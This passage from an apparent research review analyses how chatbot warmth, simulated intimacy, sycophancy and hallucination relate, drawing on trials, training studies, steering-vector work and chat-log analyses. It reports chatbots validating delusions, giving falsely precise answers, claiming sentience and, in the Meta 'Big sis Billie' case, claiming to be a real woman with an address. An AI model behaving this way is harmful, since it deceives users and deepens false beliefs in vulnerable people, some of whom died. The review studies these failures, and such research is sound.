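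The null result is stronger evidence about expressive voices than about intimacy. The engaging voice sounded happier and more empathetic than the neutral one, but automated classifiers rated 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. The text chatbot's words therefore offered at least as much emotional support as those of the version meant to be most engaging. The chatbot also didn't act like a partner who claimed to miss the user when the topic was personal.

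Among people who were emotionally dependent on chatbots at the start, those who used the engaging voice ended the month less dependent than those who used text. This subgroup result goes against the idea that a more humanlike chatbot creates more dependence.

Kirk's trial found effects and this one didn't. A likely reason is that Kirk and colleagues changed what the chatbot said about itself and the relationship. The trials' outcome measures also differed, but neither trial found that a more intimate or expressive chatbot had a significant effect on loneliness or contact with other people.

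### When a friendly chatbot agrees

Trust could also depend on how intimacy combines with validation. When a chatbot agrees with everything, a friendly manner may make it seem more supportive than a neutral one would, or less sincere. Sun and Wang (2025) tested this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* by varying friendliness and agreement separately.

In one experiment, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for about six minutes. For half the participants, the chatbot adapted to their opinion, stressing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics. For the other half, it kept presenting both sides. Within each half, the chatbot was either warm and full of praise or neutral and professional. All four versions had the same background information, which should have limited differences in factual accuracy.

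Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| | Neutral | Complimentary |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives both sides** | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| **Adapts to the user** | 4.09 | 3.55 |

Adding compliments raised perceived authenticity by 0.32 points when the chatbot gave both sides but lowered it by 0.54 points when the chatbot agreed with the user. This interaction, in the sense used for the eight-cell grid, was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Participants also trusted a chatbot less when it seemed less authentic. One participant compared the flattering, agreeable version to a "yes man". Another, whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, thought it agreed because he was making good points.

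Complimentary chatbots gave people a stronger sense of contact with someone (4.10 against 3.56), and people who felt this more strongly also tended to report higher trust. Friendliness may therefore raise trust by making a chatbot seem present and lower it by making agreement seem insincere.

The effects on belief were weak, and attitudes towards self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. The neutral, agreeable chatbot had the highest share of participants whose opinion stayed the same or strengthened, 72.9% against 67.9% for the complimentary, agreeable one. With about 56 people in each group, that gap is roughly three people. The average change was slightly larger for the chatbots that gave both sides.

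The experiment doesn't test simulated intimacy itself, because a chatbot can praise users without claiming to be their friend. The instructions for the complimentary version also included "You're absolutely right!", which is validation, so the experiment didn't fully separate friendliness from agreement. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. In Cheng and colleagues' study, friendly rewrites had no significant effect on people's judgements of their own conduct. Both studies suggest that a few warm phrases from an unfamiliar chatbot don't reliably make its claims more convincing. Such phrases can also make flattery easier to spot.

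That may change over time. A compliment that seems insincere after six minutes might seem natural from a companion that has remembered a user's worries for months. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

### Perceived intelligence and perceived consciousness

If people trust a chatbot more because they think it has feelings, then simulated intimacy, which encourages that belief, could make them more likely to believe everything else it says. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined this possibility by separating two kinds of mental state that people attribute to chatbots: "experience", which covers emotions and consciousness, and "intelligence", which covers reasoning and planning.

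Dohnány and colleagues report that in a general knowledge task, people's belief shifts depended more on how intelligent they considered the chatbot than on how conscious. This is a problem for the trust route, because a user can believe that a chatbot has feelings without believing that it is knowledgeable. Kirk's results fit this, since the relationship-seeking chatbots seemed more conscious to people but not more helpful.

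However, a correlation cannot show what would happen if someone became convinced that a particular chatbot was conscious. General knowledge is also where intelligence should matter most. A user who asks whether his family really understands him may care more about whether the chatbot knows him and wishes him well. Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment with personal questions and a chatbot that people have known for months.

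Some claims, such as "I love you" and "I promise," also make sense only if the chatbot has a mind. A person who believes that a chatbot is conscious may accept these claims even if he would check its dates and sums. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises the concern that people who wrongly attribute a mind to a chatbot may misplace their trust in it and neglect their relationships with other people.

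### What people mean when they call a chatbot conscious

A user who says "she loves me" about a chatbot may not believe it. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that could explain such a statement. Only some of them are beliefs, and only two are delusions. Some people say such things to fit in with an online community, and others play along because it makes the conversation more enjoyable. Someone might also treat a chatbot as conscious out of caution while suspending judgement.

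Questionnaires can miss these distinctions. The 4.9-point rise in belief that AI is conscious could mean that more people were convinced, or that more had got used to talking as if it were true. Kirk and colleagues did ask separately whether AI *seems* conscious and whether it *is*, and answers to the second question changed less than half as much as answers to the first. But neither question tests whether a person would keep the belief despite contrary evidence, which would make it a delusion.

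Peters then asks whether an irrational belief in a conscious chatbot can ever be good for a person's knowledge. He uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of *epistemic innocence*. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it meets two conditions:

1. It brings a significant epistemic benefit, meaning that it helps the person to gain, keep or use knowledge.
2. The person has no less irrational belief available that would bring the same benefit.

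An alternative can be unavailable because the person can't conceive of it, because giving up the belief would be too painful, or because the alternative makes no sense to them.

Peters argues that some users meet both conditions. One is a newcomer who can't understand how a machine without a mind could talk so well. Believing that it is conscious gives her an explanation and keeps her curious, whereas an expert's denial only baffles her. Another is a bereaved or housebound person who tells his life story to a chatbot because he thinks it understands him. Telling the story helps him preserve his memories and sense of who he is, and he might stop if he lost the belief. Peters does not excuse a user who could see friends but finds the chatbot more convenient, or a developer who knows better and profits from the belief.

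The second condition is the weak point of the argument. The housebound man might benefit just as much from pretending that the chatbot understands him, much as people pretend when they write to an imaginary reader. If so, a less irrational attitude was available to him. Peters allows that people may not always need to attribute consciousness to a chatbot to be comforted by it, though he thinks believing it is conscious makes it easier to feel understood. In Kirk's trial, people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot felt more understood but were no healthier emotionally. However, results for the average British adult are weak evidence about someone who has nobody else to talk to.

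Innocence in this sense is about blame, not safety. Peters accepts that delusions about chatbots can do far more harm than good, and he mentions two deaths. A Belgian man in his thirties killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called "Eliza". He had offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot would save humanity. In 2024 a 14-year-old died by suicide after a chatbot character urged him to "come home to me as soon as possible".

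Peters infers that both users probably believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot was conscious, because they seem to have thought it could make promises or understand an offer. That inference is plausible but uncertain. A person could think an AI could prevent a climate catastrophe without thinking it feels anything, and a teenager can be desperately attached to a character he knows is fictional. The teenager could have been harmed by depending on the chatbot without believing anything false about it.

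### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The false belief is much easier to identify in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, which Reuters reported in August 2025. Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive impairment after a stroke, had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set off to meet her, fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries three days later.

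Philosophers can argue about whether a chatbot is conscious, but a chatbot's claim to be a real woman living at a particular address is false. The chatbot's messages simulated intimacy and also fabricated facts about the chatbot itself. A study that counted them only as affection would miss the false statements that gave the user a destination.

Probably neither the affection nor the falsehood alone would have led him to make the journey. He would have had no reason to go if the persona had flirted just as much but said plainly that it was a program and could not meet anyone, or if a neutral assistant had given him a false address for a stranger. In the grid's notation, the risk is high when *h* and *i* are both 1 and close to zero when either is 0.

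The role of validation is less clear. The chatbot endorsed his hope of a romance by returning his interest, but a persona that declared its love unprompted might have had the same effect. The loss of other people doesn't explain the journey, because his family objected and he went anyway. His belief that the woman existed was not obviously a delusion. The chatbot, the only party to the conversation in a position to know, had repeatedly told him she did, and people without any impairment fall for human impostors who make similar claims.

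His impairment makes the case a poor guide to how most users would respond, but it shows that intimacy can depend on a factual claim that a company can check. Meta knew that the persona was not a real woman, and a companion chatbot can be affectionate without claiming to be human.

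## How training ties warmth, agreement and error together

A company can forbid a chatbot persona from claiming to be human, but it has less control over habits that come from training, because training changes many habits at once. Warmth, agreement and error could occur together because training rewards each of them separately, or because a model that learns one also picks up the others. There is evidence for both explanations, but researchers dispute how strong it is.

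### What raters reward

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a chatbot on example replies, which it learns to imitate. They then train it on people's preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

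A rater's choice doesn't show the reason for it, so if raters favour replies partly for agreeing with the user, the reward model will learn to reward agreement as well as accuracy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at "significant rates". Raters may also like a sympathetic tone, and they often prefer a confident made-up answer to a hedged one. Training could therefore increase all three behaviours even if none of them causes the others.

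A slight preference can have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate replies 60% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the agreeable reply then gets a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the earlier model. This multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by

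exp(reward difference / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, and a model that used to agree with 30% of claims will agree with 96%. If β is 0.5, it will agree with 49%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this path from biased comparisons to a biased reward and then to a more agreeable model. It adds that researchers often can't tell whether the reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two causes the increase.

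### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company meant to improve the model's default personality. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

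OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies.

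OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The new model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem.

This account supports a link between user feedback and validation, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no figures and did not report whether factual errors had increased. The update can't explain the replies to Allan Brooks, because OpenAI had withdrawn it before he asked about pi.

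### Agreement before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) questioned whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. One test measured social sycophancy, which includes validating users' feelings and accepting their assumptions. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies, averaged over four measures.

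| Model | After pretraining | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase came from the example replies. The researchers also tested whether models adopted users' opinions and whether they gave up correct answers under pressure. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

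Human preferences may still have had an indirect effect, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example replies. In all three models' preference data, the preferred replies scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones. The three models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models might learn differently.

The highest-scoring example replies on this measure tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. A model that imitates friendly replies may therefore also learn to agree.

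### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

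The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which were to validate users' feelings, use an inclusive "we" and make replies sound like a message to a trusted friend. The new style was therefore mostly warmth, with a little simulated intimacy. The instructions did not include agreeing with users' beliefs.

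When the researchers put the same questions to the original and warm models, the warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap changed when the researchers added a remark about the user's feelings, relationship with the chatbot or a false belief.

| What the message contained | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
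|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A remark expressing any emotion | 8.87 |
| A remark expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.24 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several analyses. In one, the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for unmodified questions.

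Warmth training apparently increased both hallucination and validation. When a trivia question contains no opinion, the model has nothing to agree with, so the warm models' additional wrong answers are plain errors. The gap in errors between the warm and original models was about 4 points wider when the user also stated a false belief, which suggests that warm models were also more inclined to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate this combination with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model expresses sympathy and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

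Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

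Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers suggest that models may have learned the trade-off from human writing, where people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who reward kindness over correctness.

### A dispute over the control

Cold replies differ from warm ones in other ways besides warmth, and a terse style might itself improve accuracy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that left ChatGPT's original replies unchanged. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on plain and warm versions of 15,870 conversations.

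Plain training often lowered scores as much as warm training did. Llama's score on common misconceptions fell by 9 points after both kinds of training, and its mathematics score fell by 14 points after plain training but rose by 2 after warm training. DeepSeek's trivia score fell by 14 points after plain training and by 5 after warm training. But warm training lowered Llama's and Qwen's trivia scores by 4 points more than plain training did. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

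This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for every additional error, especially in small models. It applies less clearly to Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models, three of which lost little or no accuracy after cold training. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which may have changed their models more. Before training, Llama already sided with the user's opinion about 96% of the time in their sycophancy test, which left little room for an increase.

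Another of their experiments suggests that warmth still makes models less honest under pressure. They built a smaller training set that resembled the tests and wrote its replies either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to the topic, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Training on the warm replies left Llama's trivia and misconceptions scores unchanged but lowered its score on a test of honesty under pressure from 50% to 27%. Training on the replies suited to the topic lowered the honesty score only to 42%. The other two models also scored higher on honesty with the varied tone than with the warm one. The experiment had no plain version of this training set, so it can't fully separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning.

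The result for sadness is also in doubt. When Shi and colleagues surrounded questions with sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks, their models became slightly less likely to agree with the user's opinion.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy and appropriate emotional support over several turns. With an ordinary prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. When instructed to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic, but they also failed more often to give support that the situation called for. About half of these new failures were severe. An instruction that concerned only accuracy therefore also changed how supportive the models were, although the test didn't retrain them.

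### What holding the other behaviours fixed leaves out

If warmth makes a model less accurate and more agreeable, an experiment that holds accuracy and agreement fixed will miss part of warmth's effect. Suppose 100 users each state a false belief, first to an original model and then to a warm one. Based on Ibrahim and colleagues' average, the warm model will give about 11 more wrong answers. If a researcher isolates tone by rewriting the replies so that both versions have the same content, the comparison will exclude those additional errors.

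Cheng and colleagues ran this kind of test with friendly rewrites, which had little effect. But training a model to be friendlier could still mislead people by changing what it says. Ibrahim and colleagues had no human participants, so they couldn't measure how many users would have believed the additional errors.

Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial let sycophancy vary along with intimacy, so its results are closer to what a company would see after releasing such a chatbot. The varied tone in Shi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the combined effect also depends on how the company trains the model.

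### Directions inside the model

Researchers have also looked for separate traces of these behaviours inside models. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers find a *direction* for praise by averaging the activations for replies with praise and subtracting the average for replies without it. They can then add this direction to the model's activations, as Kirk and colleagues did with their steering vector, to test whether the model gives more praise.

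Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody offered an opinion. For example, a user might claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model might agree, with or without adding "You are brilliant."

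A model processes text in a series of layers. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both. The researchers then added each direction to the activations and measured how much each behaviour changed, averaging the results over layers.

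| Model | Behaviour they increased | Change in that behaviour (points) | Largest change in another behaviour (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Praise and false agreement can therefore change separately, so a developer who removes flattery may leave the false agreement in place. But Vennemeyer and colleagues varied praise and correctness independently in their examples, which removed any link the two have in ordinary conversation. They also acknowledge that they had no realistic test for praise.

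The experiment also doesn't separate hallucination from validation, because a model that agrees with a false claim does both. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) comes closer to separating them by comparing giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion, which need not involve a false statement. The internal directions for the two behaviours were similar in Gemma-3-12B (0.84) but nearly unrelated in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). A classifier trained to recognise giving in on facts also worked well for opinions in Gemma, but did little better than chance in Llama. Whether endorsing a falsehood and endorsing an opinion share a mechanism may therefore depend on the model.

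Other researchers treat hallucination as a trait with its own direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues credit *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, with automating the search for such directions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines hallucination as inventing details to appear knowledgeable, and sycophancy as pleasing the user through praise and agreement. Traits with separate directions can still be related, because if the directions overlap, increasing one trait will also increase the other. Some of that overlap could come from the definitions, since both describe a model trying to make a good impression.

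Definitions of sycophancy can also include warmth. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for a sycophancy direction using a description of a man whose words are "a warm, empty echo" of the other person's thoughts. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) counts politeness, positive sentiment, flattery and failing to correct false assumptions as characteristics of sycophancy. A direction that combines these traits can't show whether a model agrees because it is warm.

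Kirk and colleagues' vector for intimacy greatly increased sycophancy, while Vennemeyer and colleagues' direction for praise hardly changed agreement in Qwen3-30B. The choice of examples may also explain this difference. If Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking examples were more agreeable as well as more intimate, their vector would have captured both.

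## What chat logs show about each cause

Volunteers in experiments talked to chatbots for minutes or weeks, and nobody reported that any of them became deluded. Logs of real conversations include people who seem to have become deluded. But nobody controlled how the chatbots in these logs behaved, so researchers can only measure how often each behaviour occurred and what tended to come before or after it.

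Three studies from 2026 analysed chat logs on a large scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic. Moore and colleagues labelled 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Mehta and colleagues used almost the same messages to estimate how delusional statements spread between user and chatbot.

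### Validation and false precision

Sharma and colleagues looked for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models do most of the reading. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest on a four-step scale.

| Grade | What the chatbot does |
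|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information, corrects misunderstandings and admits uncertainty |
| Mild | Is sycophantic or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information |

About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) received the severe grade. In 0.048% of conversations, the user also appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, as when they thanked Claude for opening their eyes or acted on the belief.

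To find out how the distortion happened, the researchers sorted 7,200 conversations graded moderate or severe into 132 clusters of similar behaviour. A model then summarised each cluster and coded the summary for the mechanisms it mentioned. The most common was sycophantic validation, followed by *false precision*, which means giving unwarranted detail about something nobody can know. In an invented example, a chatbot tells a man there is an 87% chance his former girlfriend will call by Friday. Diagnosing absent people ("he is clearly a narcissist"), fabricating information, and divination, such as reading tarot cards, were less common.

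Sharma and colleagues conclude that chatbots distort reality less by inventing false information than by validating existing beliefs or sounding too sure about uncertain matters. In one cluster of severe cases, Claude combined validation with overconfidence. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, it treated technical glitches and social media activity as proof that users were the targets of a conspiracy, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". "CONFIRMED" endorses the user's suspicion, and "100% certain" claims a certainty that Claude could not have had.

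This is the best available evidence that validation is the most common problem in everyday use, but the size of its lead over factual error depends on how one classifies false precision. Nobody can look up the chance that a former girlfriend will call, as they could a date, but the figure of 87% still implies knowledge that the chatbot doesn't have, much as the specific wrong birthdays did in Kalai and colleagues' test. If false precision and confident diagnoses of strangers count as hallucination, error comes much closer to validation. The researchers coded each cluster for every mechanism its summary mentioned, so the categories overlap and the figures can't be used to determine how close.

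The method also makes validation easier to find than error. A model can recognise "you're absolutely right" from the transcript alone, but detecting an invented drug dose or court ruling requires facts from outside the transcript. The distortions were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which no model could check. A cluster summary may also leave out a false statement that occurred in only a few of the cluster's conversations.

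The scale has a similar bias. Its mild grade covers a chatbot's failure to correct the user's small mistakes, but no grade specifically covers the chatbot's own small mistakes. A conversation can receive the severe grade because the chatbot confirmed a delusion, provided fabricated information or did both, so the 0.076% can't be divided between validation and hallucination. The grades are also approximate. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one step of a human rater's, but the scale has only four steps, and one step can separate moderate from severe.

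In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user had evidently adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted in ways that did not fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted, partly because these users often expressed regret. Users who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, so developers can't rely on their ratings to detect the problem.

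The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model shared the users' preference. They had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that invited a chatbot to distort the user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions, and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. They generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to accept the invitation as the average reply, so using this reward model neither worsened the problem much nor corrected it.

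### Counting factual errors

Moore and colleagues' data are also much better suited to measuring validation than factual error. The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing a type of message from the user or the chatbot. A language model scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and messages above a cutoff counted as examples of that code. The researchers checked a small sample by hand. The table shows selected codes for chatbot messages. The percentages are averages across participants, so that people with very long logs don't dominate the results.

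| Chatbot behaviour | Share of messages | Labels that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses a friendly bond | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |
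| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

Moore and colleagues report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and Futurism gives the same figure. They counted a message as sycophantic if it matched any of six codes, so the total depends on which codes they included and where they set the cutoffs. The paper is also inconsistent about which code was most common. In the text it is restating what the user had said, at 36.3%, but in the table of frequencies affirmation is far more common.

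The sycophancy category covers more than validating beliefs. Its affirmation code includes reassurance about feelings, which can be mere warmth. Another of the six codes covers a chatbot claiming to understand the user better than other people do. This is simulated intimacy, and the paper's table lists it under relationships, although the text lists it under sycophancy. The 70% figure shows that the chatbots were supportive in almost every way at once, so it is little help in telling which kind of support mattered.

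None of the 28 codes covers ordinary factual error. An invented source or a wrong account of a theorem would not be coded as "endorses a delusion" unless it supported something impossible or extremely implausible. Messages that do get this code are usually both false and validating. The codebook gives "You birthed the age of conscious emergence" as an example of both endorsing a delusion and ascribing grand significance.

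The closest match to hallucination is the code for misrepresented abilities, which would cover ChatGPT's false claim that it had reported itself to OpenAI. But the codebook's example is a line of erotic role-play in which the chatbot describes physical contact, so some of these messages are false only because the chatbot is playing a lover. Human raters also confirmed only 5 of the 14 labels they checked for this code. If that rate held throughout the logs, the true share of such messages would be about 13%, not 37%. Fourteen messages are too few for a firm correction, but the logs are clearly a much weaker measure of false claims about abilities than of claims of sentience.

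The omission matters in at least one case. Moore and colleagues describe a user who came to believe they had found a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's "erroneous explanation of physics". The chatbot flattered the user for deciding to notify space agencies. The error may have started the belief, and validation may then have sustained it. The codes would cover the flattery but not the mistake about physics, so the coded logs are not evidence that factual errors were rare or harmless.

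### Romance, attachment and longer conversations

The evidence on simulated intimacy is better, because the program detected romantic messages and claims of sentience fairly reliably. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages to the average participant, but in more than a fifth of their messages overall. A few people with very long logs must therefore have received most of these messages.

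Moore and colleagues used a regression to test whether such messages came before longer conversations. For each code, they fitted an equation of the form

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × position + error.

*Code* is 1 if a message has the code and 0 if it doesn't, and *position* is the share of the conversation already over. Because the outcome is a logarithm, exp(β₁) is the remaining length of conversations with such a message divided by that of conversations without one at the same point. For romantic interest from either side, the ratio was more than 2. For chatbot claims of sentience, the paper's text gives an increase of more than 50%, while Moore told Futurism that conversations became about twice as long after either kind of message.

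This fits the idea that intimacy does harm by keeping people talking, which Kirk and colleagues' trial could hardly test because it fixed the length of the conversations. But people who want a companion may both flirt more and talk longer. The regression doesn't compare each person with themselves, so this difference between people could look like an effect of the messages. It also examines one code at a time, so if romantic messages contain more praise, praise could account for some of the extra length. Each message from the relevant speaker counts as a separate data point, which gives a few very long romances a lot of weight.

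The researchers also found that within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience, compared with the average across all the logs. Because that average includes logs with hardly any romance, some of the increase must reflect the difference between romantic and other conversations rather than the chatbot's response to a particular message.

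Users were about 0.4 times as likely as usual to voice a delusion after a romantic message, so romance and delusional talk tended to occur in different parts of the logs. Moore and colleagues noticed a similar division between people: some befriended the chatbot and believed they were making fantastic discoveries together, while others had a romantic relationship with it. These patterns weigh against the idea that declarations of love directly make people state more delusions of every kind. Such declarations might still have that effect over weeks, which a window of three messages would miss.

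Beliefs about the chatbot could also lead to other beliefs. Having read the logs, Moore and colleagues think that belief in the chatbot's sentience often came before other delusions. One participant, who was in love with a chatbot, believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was therefore committing genocide. This person later died by suicide. If the chatbot encouraged the belief in its sentience, simulated intimacy may have contributed to false beliefs about both the chatbot and OpenAI.

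Sharma and colleagues treated users' attachment to the chatbot as an "amplifying factor", which doesn't mislead anyone by itself but might make harm more likely. A user who said "you understand me better than anyone" would count as moderately attached. Among conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm became more common as attachment increased. Of the four factors studied, attachment and treating the chatbot as a superior authority were most strongly associated with harm.

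These signs of harm included regretted actions as well as false beliefs. A user can also become attached to a chatbot that never claims to care. Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, ahead of a romantic partner, and a warm, professional tone could be enough for that. Attached users may also tell the chatbot more about their lives, which would make any harm easier to detect. The finding is evidence that attached users are at greater risk, but it doesn't show how much Claude's expressions of affection contributed.

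### Self-consistency and the four paths of influence

The counts don't explain why a chatbot would keep supporting a belief after its user had begun to doubt it, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Allan Brooks. Mehta and colleagues addressed this with a model of four paths along which delusional statements could spread:

- from chatbot to user, which they call reinforcement
- from user to chatbot, called mirroring
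- from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, called entrenchment
- from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones, called self-consistency

In the model, each delusional message gives a push along two paths, one to each speaker. The push makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades. For a chatbot message, the model says that

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂,

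where *z*₁ is the accumulated push from the user's messages and *z*₂ the accumulated push from the chatbot's own. Each β measures how strong a fresh push is. The equation for user messages has the same form. The half-life is the number of turns by the affected speaker before half of a push is gone. The estimates below come from the revised version of the study.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
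|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first, but only about 1% of it remains after three turns, compared with about 44% of the chatbot's influence on itself. The effect of repeated delusional messages can therefore build up much more when they come from the chatbot than when they come from the user. On average, the accumulated influence of the chatbot's own messages roughly tripled its odds of endorsing a delusion (exp(1.09) ≈ 3). For about a quarter of its messages, the odds increased more than sevenfold.

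Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to cause sharp, short-lived increases in delusional content, while chatbots keep it going. They argue that public discussion overemphasizes sycophancy, which they identify with the influence that users and chatbots have on each other, because self-consistency had a stronger effect.

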